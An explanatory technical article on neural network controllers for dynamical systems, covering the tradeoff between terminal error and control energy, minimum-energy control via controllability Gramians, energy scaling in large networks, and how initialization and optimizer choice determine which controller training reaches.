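# Control energy and task error in learned neural controllers: why training can favour cheap but inaccurate solutions

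## The control task, the controller and the two costs

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a system towards a target state. For example, it might move a robot arm to a position, return a power grid to a common frequency, or reduce the number of infections in an epidemic. Its performance is measured by the distance between the target and the state the system reaches, and by the effort the controller uses, which control theorists call control energy. A controller that pushes too weakly saves energy but falls short of the target. Reaching a target exactly takes a minimum amount of energy, so a trained controller that uses less must have missed.

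*Near-Optimal Control of Dynamical Systems with Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Böttcher and Asikis, 2022) shows the effect in a small experiment. The controller had a single adjustable number, a constant push, and had to bring a one-dimensional system from 0 to 1 in one unit of time. Only a constant of about 0.58 does so, and its energy is about 0.17. Between the 60th and 70th rounds of training, the push became too weak and the state stopped short of 1, so the energy dropped below 0.17 while the error at the target rose. With further training, the energy climbed back to 0.17 as the error vanished. Choosing a controller by energy alone would therefore favour one from those middle rounds over the finished one.

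### The system and the controller

A system, in this sense, is anything whose condition changes over time by a known rule. Its state x(t) is the list of numbers that describes the condition at time t, for instance the position and speed of a block, or the share of infected people in each of a hundred towns. The control signal u(t) is the input that the controller applies at time t. The rule gives the rate of change of the state from the current state, the control signal and sometimes the time itself:

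dx/dt = f(x(t), u(t), t)

A control task adds a starting state x(0), a final time T (the horizon), and a target state x\*, where the system should be at time T.

The controller is the network that produces u(t). Its output depends on its parameters, the weights and biases that training adjusts. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (Böttcher, 2025) distinguishes two designs by their input. An open-loop controller receives only the time, so its whole signal is fixed before the system starts to move. A closed-loop controller receives the current state, so it can respond to what has happened.

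The simplest useful example, which Böttcher and Asikis also study, has a state x that moves at exactly the rate u:

dx/dt = u, x(0) = 0, x\* = −1, T = 1

An open-loop controller can solve this task by outputting −1 throughout. A closed-loop controller can solve it by dividing the remaining distance by the remaining time, u = (−1 − x)/(1 − t). *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) gives a general formula for minimum-energy feedback, which reduces to this expression for a system this simple. If nothing disturbs the system, both controllers produce the same signal. If a disturbance halfway through leaves the state at −0.3 instead of −0.5, the open-loop controller keeps outputting −1 and ends at −0.8, while the closed-loop controller changes its output to −1.4 and reaches −1.

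### Terminal loss and control energy

The terminal error is the distance between x(T) and x\*. Training usually works with its square, and the terminal loss is half of that:

L = ½ (x(T) − x\*)²

When the state has several components, the squared distance between x(T) and x\* replaces the simple square. The factor of one half is a convenience that makes the derivative of L with respect to x(T) equal to the miss, x(T) − x\*.

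Control energy is half the squared control signal, added up over the whole interval:

E = ½ ∫₀ᵀ u(t)² dt

Not every paper includes the factor of 1/2 in its definition of energy. For the same task and optimal signal, Böttcher and Asikis report an energy of about 0.157 with the factor, while *Gradient-free training of neural ODEs for system identification and control* (2023) reports 0.313 without it, so the two results agree.

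The meaning of the energy depends on the application. *AI Pontryagin or how artificial neural networks learn to control dynamical systems* (Böttcher, Antulov-Fantulin and Asikis, 2022) describes it as roughly the power supplied to electrical and mechanical parts in technical networks, and as the resources consumed by a change of behaviour in social networks, such as the economic and social cost of distancing rules. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equation Control of Dynamics on Graphs* (Asikis, Böttcher and Antulov-Fantulin, 2021) uses it for the intensity of quarantine, on the grounds that a society may not accept a blanket lockdown at full strength. In a medical example from Böttcher, u is the dose of an antibiotic against the gut pathogen *C. difficile*, and a penalty on the squared dose encourages sparing use.

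In many of these cases the integral of u² is only a proxy for the resource we want to save, so a low E is useful only to the extent that u² tracks that resource. Squaring gives a short, hard push more energy than a long, gentle one. In the running example, a push of −2 for half the time covers the same distance as a push of −1 for the whole time but has twice the energy, 1 instead of 0.5. A thruster that burns fuel in proportion to its thrust would use the same amount of fuel either way, and a patient would receive the same total dose. For a block that slides against friction, Böttcher instead uses mechanical work, which is force times speed, summed over time. A motor that holds a load still does no work, however large its u². In the oscillator networks in *AI Pontryagin*, u = 1 means no intervention, so even the uncontrolled network has a positive control energy.

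For the running example both costs take a line of arithmetic. The table compares five open-loop signals.

| Control signal | State reached at T = 1 | Terminal error | Terminal loss L | Control energy E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| u = −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| u = −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| u = −2t | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| u = −1.2 | −1.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The constant signal u = −1 is the minimum-energy control, meaning that it reaches the target exactly with the least energy. Any other signal that brings the state to −1 can be written as u(t) = −1 + v(t), where the deviation v must average to zero over the interval, or the state would end up somewhere else. Squaring and integrating gives E = ½ + ½ ∫ v² dt, since the cross term contains only the average of v and drops out. Any deviation therefore adds energy, and for u = −2t it adds one sixth. Böttcher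 and Asikis reach the same answer through Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that every optimal control signal has to satisfy. For this system, the signal must be constant to satisfy the principle, and it must equal distance divided by time for the state to arrive on time.

No accurate controller can therefore use less energy than 0.5. The signal u = −0.8 uses 36 per cent less but misses the target by 0.2. High energy does not guarantee accuracy either, since u = −1.2 uses more energy than the minimum-energy control and also misses by 0.2. For linear systems, we can calculate exactly how the minimum energy grows as the permitted error shrinks.

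### How training works

Training starts from a network with some initial parameters, often small random numbers, and repeats the same round many times:

1. Simulate the system from time 0 to time T, with the network supplying the control signal. The simplest method cuts the interval into short steps and at each one adds the step length times the rate of change to the state.
2. Compare the final state with the target and compute the loss.
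3. Work backwards through every step of the simulation to find out how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. These sensitivities together form the gradient, and software for automatic differentiation computes them.
4. Move each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and start again.

Researchers call one such round an epoch. They stop after a set number of rounds or once the loss has fallen below a threshold.

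Computing the gradient by working backwards through the whole simulation takes time. A faster variant computes it at only one moment of the simulation in each training round. Böttcher and Asikis tested both methods on a two-dimensional linear system. The faster variant completed about 125 rounds per second, compared with 65 for the full method, and both produced signals close to the minimum-energy control. The full method needed a smaller learning rate to converge quickly, and it became less stable late in training.

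In its simplest form, the fourth step is gradient descent, which subtracts from each parameter its gradient times a small number η, the learning rate. If the controller in the running example has one parameter c and outputs the constant u = c, the final state is c, the loss is ½(c + 1)², and the gradient is c + 1. Starting from c = 0 with η = 0.1, the first update moves c to −0.1 and the second to −0.19, with each update removing a tenth of the remaining error. A learning rate of 1 would solve this problem in a single step. Above 2, each step overshoots so far that the error grows, and training diverges.

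With more parameters, the gradient for each one is still the product of the miss, x(T) − x\*, and the sensitivity of the final state to that parameter. Updates therefore shrink as the system gets closer to the target and stop when the miss is zero. They also stop, whatever the miss, if no parameter influences the final state. A set of parameters at which the update is zero is a fixed point of training, so more rounds don't change it.

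Most of the experiments on neural controllers use Adam, a refinement of gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares, and scales the step by the ratio between them, so that a parameter with small but steady gradients still moves at a reasonable pace. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) notes that practitioners tend to choose Adam or a similar method by default for its speed, without much attention to convergence theory. The running averages keep a parameter moving in the same direction for a while after its gradient has changed sign, so Adam can overshoot a solution and then return. An overshoot of this kind produced the dip in energy between the 60th and 70th rounds of the experiment with the constant push.

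### Two objectives

So far the loss has been L alone, so energy plays no part in training. The signals u = −1 and u = −2t both have L = 0, so minimising L gives no reason to switch from one to the other. The terminal loss also does not limit energy. *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* compares minimum-energy feedback with a controller borrowed from generative modelling, where networks learn to remove noise step by step. Both controllers approach the target, but the one from generative modelling needs infinite energy.

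The alternative is to add the energy to the loss, with a penalty weight μ:

L + μE

The weight μ sets how much an energy saving counts against an increase in terminal loss, so at μ = 0.1, saving 0.1 in energy offsets an increase of 0.01 in the loss. With μ = 0 the penalty disappears, and as μ grows without limit the best signal tends to u = 0, a controller that does nothing. This objective is a special case of the usual form in optimal control, a running cost summed over time plus a terminal cost. Ye writes this objective with the signs reversed, as rewards to maximize, which is also the convention in reinforcement learning.

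Neither objective is the same as the minimum-energy problem, which is to find the signal with the lowest E among those that reach the target exactly. Minimizing L + μE can favour a signal that misses the target if the reduction in μE is larger than the increase in L.

Asikis and colleagues left energy out of the loss to save computation. Including it means collecting the control inputs at every time step and backpropagating through all of them, and a large network can have many inputs. Böttcher and Asikis add that an energy term also requires finding a suitable μ, which can take a separate search.

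### Where the question came from

Neural networks have long been used in control, but early work mostly used shallow networks and linear systems. For harder systems, engineers often trained a second network to imitate the system, because they could not send gradients through the real equations. Neural ordinary differential equations, which Ricky Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, removed the need for this second network by letting gradients pass through the numerical solver of a differential equation. In the original version, a network supplies the whole rule for how the state changes, but in control that rule is already known, so the network supplies only u.

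Asikis and colleagues first posted this method in June 2020, and their revised paper of October 2021 calls it NODEC, for neural-ODE control. They tested closed-loop controllers on networks of coupled oscillators and on an epidemic model. A companion paper on open-loop control, *Implicit energy regularization of neural ordinary-differential-equation control*, followed in March 2021. The title refers to how some training runs find low-energy controllers even though the loss has no energy term. The paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2022 as *AI Pontryagin*. On a lattice of 2,500 oscillators, Böttcher and colleagues needed about one second of training on average, compared with 74 seconds for a conventional method that includes an energy term and solves a second set of equations alongside the system's own.

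In June 2022 Böttcher and Asikis studied which initial weights, optimizers and network shapes produce the low energies. They used the running example because they could solve its training equations by hand. In his 2025 review, Böttcher considered the block with friction, first training on the terminal error alone and then adding the work term with a weight μ. With the settings he chose for the second case, the terminal loss was lowest at a μ of about 0.002, but training without the work term could reach a smaller terminal loss for a similar amount of work.

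## How much energy a given accuracy requires

In the running example, a controller that stops short of the target can use less than the 0.5 needed for exact arrival. Suppose it leaves a fraction r of the distance uncovered, so that the state ends at −(1 − r). The cheapest signal that does this is again a constant, u = −(1 − r), and its two costs are

L = r²/2 and E = (1 − r)²/2

Since √(2L) equals r and √(2E) equals 1 − r,

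√(2L) + √(2E) = 1

This curve is the energy-error frontier of the task. A controller on the frontier can use less energy only by increasing its error. The signal u = −2t lies above the frontier because a constant signal reaches the same final state with less energy.

Covering half the distance takes a quarter of the full energy, and covering nine tenths takes 81 per cent. The last tenth adds 0.095, nineteen times as much as the first tenth. Because the horizon is fixed, the controller has to push harder throughout the interval to get a little further. Energy grows with the square of the push, so the same small increase in push adds more energy when the push is already strong.

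The loss follows the opposite pattern, with the first tenth of the distance lowering L by 0.095 and the last tenth by only 0.005. A controller that stops at nine tenths of the distance has 1 per cent of the original loss left and uses 19 per cent less energy than one that goes all the way. As the controller gets closer to the target, each further step takes more energy and lowers the loss by less.

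The frontier also depends on the horizon. With a horizon of T instead of 1, reaching the target exactly takes energy 1/(2T), so doubling the horizon halves the energy.

### Detecting a miss from the energy

In the running example, any controller with an energy E below 0.5 misses the target. Its terminal error is at least 1 − √(2E), the value on the frontier, so a controller with an energy of 0.4 misses by more than 0.1.

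Using more than the minimum energy does not guarantee accuracy. For example, the signal u = 2 sin(2πt) uses twice the minimum but returns the state to its starting value of 0.

The minimum energy needed to reach the target depends on which signals the controller can produce. In the experiment with a single constant push, where Böttcher and Asikis saw the energy dip, a constant signal needs an energy of at least 0.169, while a signal of any shape needs at least 0.157. A constant controller with an energy of 0.16 therefore misses the target, although a signal that varies over time could reach it with that energy. The simulation also changes the minimum slightly. With the interval cut into 100 steps and the simplest numerical method, the minimum for a signal of any shape is 0.159 instead of 0.157.

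### The minimum energy of a linear system

The same reasoning works for any linear system, which has the form

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

The matrix A describes how the components of the state affect one another, and B describes which of them the control signal pushes. Without control, the system drifts from x(0) to e^(AT)x(0) by time T, where e^(AT) is the matrix exponential. The controller only has to make up the gap between that point and the target:

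v = x\* − e^(AT)x(0)

A push at time t keeps having an effect until the end, because the system carries it forward. By time T it has moved the state by e^(A(T−t))Bu(t), and these contributions have to add up to v:

∫₀ᵀ e^(A(T−t)) B u(t) dt = v

The cheapest signal that meets this condition depends on the controllability Gramian, a matrix that sums up how strongly pushes at different times can move the final state. With a prime for the transpose of a matrix, the Gramian and the minimum-energy control are

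W = ∫₀ᵀ e^(At) B B′ e^(A′t) dt

u(t) = B′ e^(A′(T−t)) W⁻¹ v

Substituting this signal into the condition gives WW⁻¹v, which is v, so the system arrives at the target. Any other signal that arrives differs from it by a deviation whose contributions add up to zero. For that reason the cross term in the energy vanishes, as it did in the running example, and the deviation can only add energy. The minimum is therefore

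E = ½ v′W⁻¹v

In the running example, A is 0 and B is 1, so W = 1, v = −1 and E = ½. For the system in the constant-push experiment, dx/dt = x + u, the Gramian W is (e² − 1)/2, or about 3.19, and v is 1. The minimum energy E is 0.157, less than a third of the running example's for the same distance, because this system amplifies early pushes.

When the state has several components, W has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the components of the gap along these directions, then

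E = ½ (v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …)

The system is easy to push in directions with large eigenvalues. With energy E, a controller can move the final state by up to √(2Eλ) along a direction with eigenvalue λ. The states reachable with a given energy form an ellipsoid (Gusev, 2020), which is long in the easy directions and thin in the hard ones. No amount of energy can move the system in a direction whose eigenvalue is zero.

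### A system with an easy and a hard direction

A two-state system that appears in several papers on neural controllers shows how uneven the directions can be. Its matrix A has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), B is (1, 0), and T is 1, so

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = x₁

The control signal pushes only x₁, and x₂ changes only through x₁. A push of size 1 changes the state by (eˢ, eˢ − 1) after a time s. Integrating the squares and product of these two terms gives a Gramian with the rows (3.195, 1.476) and (1.476, 0.758). Its eigenvalues are 3.89 for the easy direction, (0.90, 0.43), in which x₁ and x₂ rise together, and 0.0622 for the hard direction, (−0.43, 0.90), in which x₂ rises while x₁ falls. Moving the final state a given distance therefore takes about 63 times as much energy in the hard direction as in the easy one.

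Böttcher and colleagues steer this system from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0). Without control it would drift to (2.72, 2.22), a distance of 3.51 from the target. The minimum energy needed to reach the target is 7.27, or 14.53 in their convention, which omits the factor of one half. The hard direction accounts for 6 per cent of the square of that distance but 80 per cent of the energy.

The controller needs that energy to drive x₁ from 1 down to about −1 and then back to 0, because x₂ falls only while x₁ is negative. The minimum-energy control starts at −8.2, changes sign about halfway through and ends at +5.0.

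The table gives the least energy for several terminal errors in this task.

| Terminal error | Least control energy E | Share of the energy for exact arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 3.51 (no control) | 0 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 1.24 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2.43 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 5.98 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 7.13 | 98% |
| 0 | 7.27 | 100% |

In the two-state system, a terminal error of 0.5 is a seventh of the uncontrolled error, and reaching it takes only a third of the energy. The same proportional reduction would take 73 per cent in the running example. The two-state system needs a smaller share because a controller can close most of the gap in the easy direction and little of it in the hard one. Gradient training on the terminal error also tends to reduce the error in the easy direction first, and an energy penalty leaves most of the remaining error in the hard direction.

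The length of the gap is a poor guide to the energy needed to close it. Böttcher and Asikis use the same system but go from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, −1). This gap is shorter, at 2.39 instead of 3.51, but the minimum energy is more than four times as high, at 31.8. The energy is higher because the hard direction accounts for about 69 per cent of the gap's squared length, up from 6 per cent.

*Implicit energy regularization of neural ordinary-differential-equation control* reports that the initial controllers in the first task had energies between 5 and 7, or 2.5 to 3.5 with the factor of one half included. Reaching the target exactly takes at least 7.27, so they must all have missed it, and even the one with the highest energy missed by at least 0.35. Training had to more than double the energy to reach the target, so the low energy at the end of a successful run is not the result of a steady decrease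 from a wasteful start.

### Large networks with few inputs

In a network with hundreds of nodes and only a few control inputs, moving the state in hard directions can take enormously more energy than moving it in easy ones. Most papers on this subject omit the factor of 1/2 from the definition of energy, which does not change the growth rates.

Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, give a simple example. In a chain of n nodes, each node passes half of its value to the next at every time step, and the controller can push only the first. For the last node to receive a value of 1, the push must be 2ⁿ⁻¹. The energy is half the square of the push, or ½ × 4ⁿ⁻¹, which is about 131,000 for ten nodes and 137 billion for twenty. A controller can in principle bring the chain to any state, but no real actuator could supply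 this much energy.

Using less than the minimum energy proves that a controller missed its target, but even a huge shortfall does not imply a large error. Suppose the task is to bring the last of the chain's twenty nodes to 0.01 and leave the others at 0. The minimum energy is about 14 million, yet a controller that does nothing misses by only 0.01.

Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that in a stable, symmetric network with a fixed number of controlled nodes, the energy needed for the hardest direction grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Their lower bound on this energy depends on the ratio of nodes to controlled nodes. For a symmetric network of 100 nodes whose eigenvalues all have a magnitude of at most 0.9, the bound is at least 100 million with one controlled node and about 0.6 with ten. The true energy may be higher, but they also show that some networks need no more energy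 as they grow if the controller reaches a fixed fraction of the nodes.

Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, find the same pattern for stable networks in continuous time with a long horizon. With N nodes and a single input, the energy for the hardest direction grows roughly as e^N. With N_D inputs it grows as e^(N/N_D), and if every node has its own input it grows more slowly than N. They also computed the energies for real networks with a single input, including an airline network, email contacts and the connections between regions of a cat's cortex. Within one network, the energies for different directions spanned more than a hundred orders of magnitude. With several inputs, the number of directions that needed relatively little energy was about equal to the number of inputs.

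Shorter horizons also require more energy. In the two-state system, halving the horizon multiplies the energy needed in the hard direction by 6.5. *Controlling complex networks* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2012) reports that in a 20-node network with one input, the worst-case energy at short times fell with roughly the 36th power of the control time. At that rate, halving the time multiplies the energy by about 70 billion. The energy eventually levels off as the horizon lengthens, as the review *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains. The exception is a system that drifts towards the target by itself, because the gap v then shrinks with time.

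The required energy does not always grow exponentially with network size. If each node in the chain passes on its full value instead of half, the Gramian is the identity matrix and every direction requires the same energy, however long the chain. Lindmark and Altafini (2018), in *Minimum energy control for complex networks*, show that networks need less energy when their own motion neither dies out nor grows quickly, as in a set of coupled oscillators. They recommend placing the inputs at nodes that influence many others but receive little influence.

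The worst direction may also have little to do with the task. *Task-Dependent Weighted Average Energy Controllability Score for Network Intervention* (2026) averages the minimum energy over the changes that an operator expects to make, so a direction in which the operator never has to move the network adds nothing to the score. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) reports that when the task concerns only some of the nodes, the energy required decreases exponentially as the number of these target nodes falls. *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (2018) reports that when inputs and targets are chosen randomly, the few targets farthest from any input account for most of the total energy.

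Allowing a small final error saves energy beyond what is saved by choosing fewer targets. *Optimal control of complex networks* (2017) shows this by minimizing a weighted sum of the final distance from the target and the energy. When the weight on energy is very small, the required energy approaches that of exact control. This is the same energy-error frontier, and in these systems the last small reduction in error can account for nearly all of the energy.

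### Nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear system, the effect of a push depends on the system's current state, which depends on all the earlier pushes. No single Gramian can therefore cover every route to the target. *Minimum-Energy Control For Control-Affine Systems* (Tamekue, Yu and Ching, 2026) replaces it with a matrix specific to one trajectory. The method starts with a trial signal, simulates the trajectory, computes the matrix along it and uses the result to construct a new signal. It repeats these steps until the signal stops changing. *Scalable iterative Gramian synthesis for control-affine systems* (Yu, Tamekue and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to five standard nonlinear systems and to 100-dimensional recurrent neural networks. The speed of convergence depended mainly on how nonlinear and how controllable the system was, and much less on its size.

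Tamekue and colleagues prove, under certain conditions, that the final signal has the least energy within a restricted class of signals. A signal outside that class might use less energy. This weakens the test for a miss, because a neural controller that uses less energy than the calculated minimum may be using such a signal. Proving a miss from the energy alone requires a lower bound that holds for every possible signal, and nobody has one for most nonlinear systems.

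A linear approximation of the system may give a badly wrong estimate of the control energy. Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2017) point out in *Locally Optimal Control of Complex Networks* that minimum-energy trajectories of linear systems can travel far from both the start and the target. An approximation that is accurate near those points may therefore be very inaccurate along the rest of the trajectory.

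Nonlinearity can also change the shape of the frontier. In a linear system the frontier is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never passes below it. This is because averaging two control signals also averages the final states they produce, and neither the terminal loss nor the energy of the averaged signal exceeds the average of the original two. In a nonlinear system, the averaged signal may lead to a different final state, so the frontier may not be convex.

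The system dx/dt = x − x³ + u has stable states at −1 and 1, separated by an unstable state at 0. Suppose a controller has to move it from −1 to 1. With plenty of time, reaching 0 takes an energy of about 0.5, and the system then drifts to 1 with almost no further control energy. A controller that leaves the state at −0.2 uses 0.46, or 92 per cent of that energy, and still misses the target by 1.2. This controller is not optimal for any penalty weight μ, because either doing nothing or going all the way always gives a lower value of L + μE.

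For small movements, a nonlinear system often has a frontier much like that of a linear one. Gusev cites a supporting theorem by Boris Polyak, which shows that a smooth nonlinear map turns a sufficiently small ball of control signals into a convex set if the map is regular enough. A task that involves crossing a ridge, however, can have a gap in the middle of its frontier.

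## Which controller training on terminal error arrives at

In the running example, infinitely many signals reach the target with zero terminal loss. Which of them training arrives at depends on the initial parameters, the optimizer, and how the network turns its parameters into a signal.

### A controller with two parameters

The effect already appears in a controller with a weight w and a bias b, which outputs

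u(t) = wt + b

Böttcher and Asikis study this controller as a network with a single linear neuron. In the running example it brings the state to w/2 + b, so it misses the target by m = w/2 + b + 1. The loss is L = ½m², and its gradient is

∂L/∂w = m/2 and ∂L/∂b = m

Both derivatives are zero only when m is zero. The fixed points of training therefore form a straight line,

w = −2(1 + b)

Every controller on this line reaches the target exactly, but the energy varies along it:

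E = (4 + b(2 + b))/6 = ½ + w²/24

The minimum-energy control has w = 0 and b = −1, and its energy is 0.5. The signal u = −2t also lies on the line.

The other fixed points all use more energy than the minimum, and none saves energy by missing the target, because the loss is zero at every exact fixed point. Böttcher and Asikis write that these points involve tradeoffs between small energies and small losses, which could suggest otherwise. If a run towards this line ends with a small loss above zero, training stopped before it had fully converged.

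### How the start and the optimizer decide the end

Plain gradient descent, which Böttcher and Asikis call steepest descent, changes w by −ηm/2 and b by −ηm in each round. Because w always changes by half as much as b, the quantity w − b/2 keeps its initial value throughout training. Call this value k. The parameters move along a straight line until they meet the line of fixed points, where

w = 0.8k − 0.4 and b = −0.8 − 0.4k

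From (w, b) = (0, 0), training ends at (−0.4, −0.8) with an energy of 0.507. From (4, 1), it ends at (2.4, −2.2) with an energy of 0.74. Only starts with k = ½, such as (0.5, 0), lead to the minimum-energy control. Training converges only if the learning rate is below 1.6, and within that range the rate affects how fast training converges but not where it ends.

Adam follows a different path. The gradient of w is always half that of b, but Adam's scaling by recent gradients cancels this factor. Both parameters therefore move by the same amount, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, so training conserves w − b instead of w − b/2. From (0, 0), Adam ends at (−⅔, −⅔). This agrees with a lemma in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017), which states that if a linear problem has a solution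 whose parameters all have the same magnitude and the signs of the first update, Adam converges to it when training starts from zero.

The table compares the two optimizers for several starts.

| Start (w, b) | End with gradient descent | Energy | End with Adam | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−0.4, −0.8) | 0.507 | (−0.67, −0.67) | 0.519 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0, −1) | 0.500 | (−0.33, −0.83) | 0.505 |
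| (1, 0) | (0.4, −1.2) | 0.507 | (0, −1) | 0.500 |
| (4, 1) | (2.4, −2.2) | 0.740 | (1.33, −1.67) | 0.574 |

Neither gradient descent nor Adam always finds the controller with lower control energy. Böttcher and Asikis derived the line of fixed points from gradient descent but ran their simulations with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.1. The two optimizers have the same fixed points but can end at different ones, so a formula for where gradient descent ends does not predict where those simulations ended.

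The same dependence appears in much larger problems outside control. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained products of two matrices to reproduce a set of measurements that infinitely many matrices would fit. Gradient descent recovered the matrix that generated the data to within a relative error of 0.3, while Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of learning rates. On real image data, the gap between the two solutions did not close as the steps became smaller. There may also be no general rule for which solution Adam reaches. *Watch Your Step* (2026) proves that in some simple linear networks for classification, under certain learning-rate schedules, no single measure of the parameters explains all of Adam's runs.

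A small change to the neuron can also change where training ends. Böttcher and Asikis replaced wt with max(0, wt), the output of a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. If w is negative, the unit outputs zero throughout, the control signal is just b, and training brings b to −1. Every start with a negative w therefore leads to the minimum-energy control, whatever the initial bias. Some starts with a positive w do too, because w falls below zero during training. Under gradient descent, the start (4, 1) does not, and still ends at an energy of 0.74. The ReLU helps because the optimal signal in this problem is constant, so the controller can produce it with b alone.

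### How a parameter update changes the signal

Gradient descent from (0, 0) starts with no energy and still ends slightly above the minimum. To see why, we can follow what a parameter update does to the control signal. In a small step of gradient descent, the signal at time t changes by approximately

Δu(t) = −η Σᵢ (∂u(t)/∂θᵢ) (∂L/∂θᵢ)

where θᵢ are the parameters. Böttcher and colleagues describe this as a gradient descent in the control signal that the descent in the parameters induces. For the two-parameter controller the formula gives

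Δu(t) = −ηm(1 + t/2)

Each training step therefore adds a push that is 50% stronger at the end of the interval than at the start. When training starts from a zero signal, the final signal is the sum of these pushes, so it has the same shape, −0.8(1 + t/2).

Suppose instead that training could adjust the signal at every moment directly, without a network. In the running example, a push moves the final state by the same amount whenever it occurs, so each training step would change the signal equally at all times. Starting from u = 0, training would end at u = −1 throughout, which is the minimum-energy control.

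This result holds for every linear system that can reach its target. The direct update at time t is B′e^(A′(T−t)) times a vector that depends on the miss. The minimum-energy control has the same form, with W⁻¹v as the vector. Any sum of these updates also has this form, and only one signal of this form reaches the target. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent from a zero signal therefore converges to the minimum-energy control, even though the loss does not include energy.

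The argument applies a standard result in linear regression to control. Wilson and colleagues explain that when many solutions fit the data, gradient descent from zero finds the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. Griss Salas and King (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, apply the idea to choosing a constant input that holds a system at a desired state. They state that if the system's state depends linearly on the input, gradient descent on the target error converges to the smallest input that produces the desired state. When several inputs produce the same state, this also requires a suitable starting point, such as zero. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) makes the same point for regression, where an arbitrary starting point leads to an arbitrary solution.

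We can calculate how much energy a nonzero initial control signal adds to the final one. Any initial signal is the sum of a part that moves the final state and a leftover part whose effects on the final state cancel out. Direct gradient descent never changes the leftover part, so the trained signal is the minimum-energy control plus the leftover. Its energy is the sum of their energies, because the cross term vanishes as before. Halving the initial signal cuts the excess energy to a quarter, which is why a small initial signal favours a low final energy.

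A network complicates this result because gradient descent updates the parameters rather than the control signal directly. If the controller's output depends linearly on its parameters, gradient descent finds the solution whose parameters are closest to their initial values. Starting from (0, 0), it reaches (−0.4, −0.8), whose squares add up to 0.8, rather than (0, −1), which uses less energy but whose squares add up to 1.

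Changing only the formula for the signal can change which controller training arrives at, even when the available signals, starting signal, loss and optimizer stay the same. Every signal wt + b can also be written as c + d(t − ½). The final state is then c, so d doesn't affect the loss and training never changes it. From a zero signal, gradient descent now reaches the minimum-energy control exactly. But the signal with w = 4 and b = 1 has c = 3 and d = 4 in the new form, and training from there ends with an energy of 1.17 instead of 0.74.

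In deeper networks, gradient descent may favour a small sum of absolute values instead of a small sum of squares. *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (2025) describes this preference in models where each coefficient is a product of several parameters. If those coefficients were the values of a control signal at successive moments, training would favour the least total push instead of the least energy. In the system dx/dt = x + u, where early pushes have the largest effect, the resulting controller would concentrate its push at the start and use far more energy than the minimum. The solutions that ReLU networks reach are harder to describe. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that in regression with high-dimensional data, these solutions only approximate the one with minimum norm.

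### How the energy changes during training

Böttcher and Asikis also derive how much the energy changes in one small step of gradient descent:

ΔE ≈ −η ∇E · ∇L

Here ∇E and ∇L are the gradients of energy and loss with respect to the parameters. The energy falls if the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees and rises if it is larger. Either can happen, even in the two-parameter controller. From (0, 0), small steps raise the energy throughout training, from 0 to 0.507. From (4, 1), the energy falls from 5.17 to 0.32 and then rises to 0.74. When the energy is lowest, the state is still close to where it began and the controller misses by 0.91.

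Once the controller reaches the target, ∇L is zero and the energy stops changing, however large ∇E is. Moving the controller from (2.4, −2.2) along the line of fixed points to (0, −1) would reduce its energy by 0.24 and keep it on target throughout, but training doesn't make this move because the loss is flat along that line. When training does end at a low energy, it is because of where it started and the path it took.

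The formula for ΔE is accurate only for small steps. When the output is linear in the parameters, the formula omits only the energy of the change in the signal, ½∫(Δu)² dt, which is never negative. In a deep network, the sensitivities of the signal also change as the parameters move, so a large step can take training towards a different set of solutions. Böttcher and colleagues therefore call for both a small initial control signal and a small learning rate. They expect such a controller to follow the system's own motion at first and to add control only gradually, as needed to reduce the remaining error.

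### Experiments on small systems

Böttcher and colleagues tested this on the two-state system with an easy and a hard direction. Their network had one hidden layer of six exponential linear units (ELUs), a smooth variant of the ReLU, and they trained it with Adam for 30,000 rounds. The trajectory took on the basic shape of the minimum-energy one between rounds 1,500 and 2,000. By the end of training, the trajectory and the energy spent over time nearly matched the optimal ones.

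As evidence for the induced gradient descent, they report that the squared changes in the weights and in the control signal were correlated, with a coefficient of 0.96 in the first 1,000 rounds and about 0.76 on average. This confirms that larger steps in the weights produced larger changes in the signal, as one would expect of most smooth networks, but it does not test whether those changes favoured low energy. The close match with the optimal trajectory is better evidence, although it comes from a single task and a starting point chosen to have low energy.

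Böttcher and Asikis varied the initial weights and biases of controllers trained to move the state of the system dx/dt = x + u from 0 to 1. The optimal signal has the minimum energy, 0.157, and decays from 0.85 to 0.31 over the interval. The controllers had two hidden layers of six ELUs and trained for 1,000 rounds with Adam. When all weights and biases started at 1, a learning rate of about 0.12 led to a nearly constant signal whose energy differed from the minimum by about 3.5 per cent. When they all started at 0.1, the smallest difference was under 0.2 per cent.

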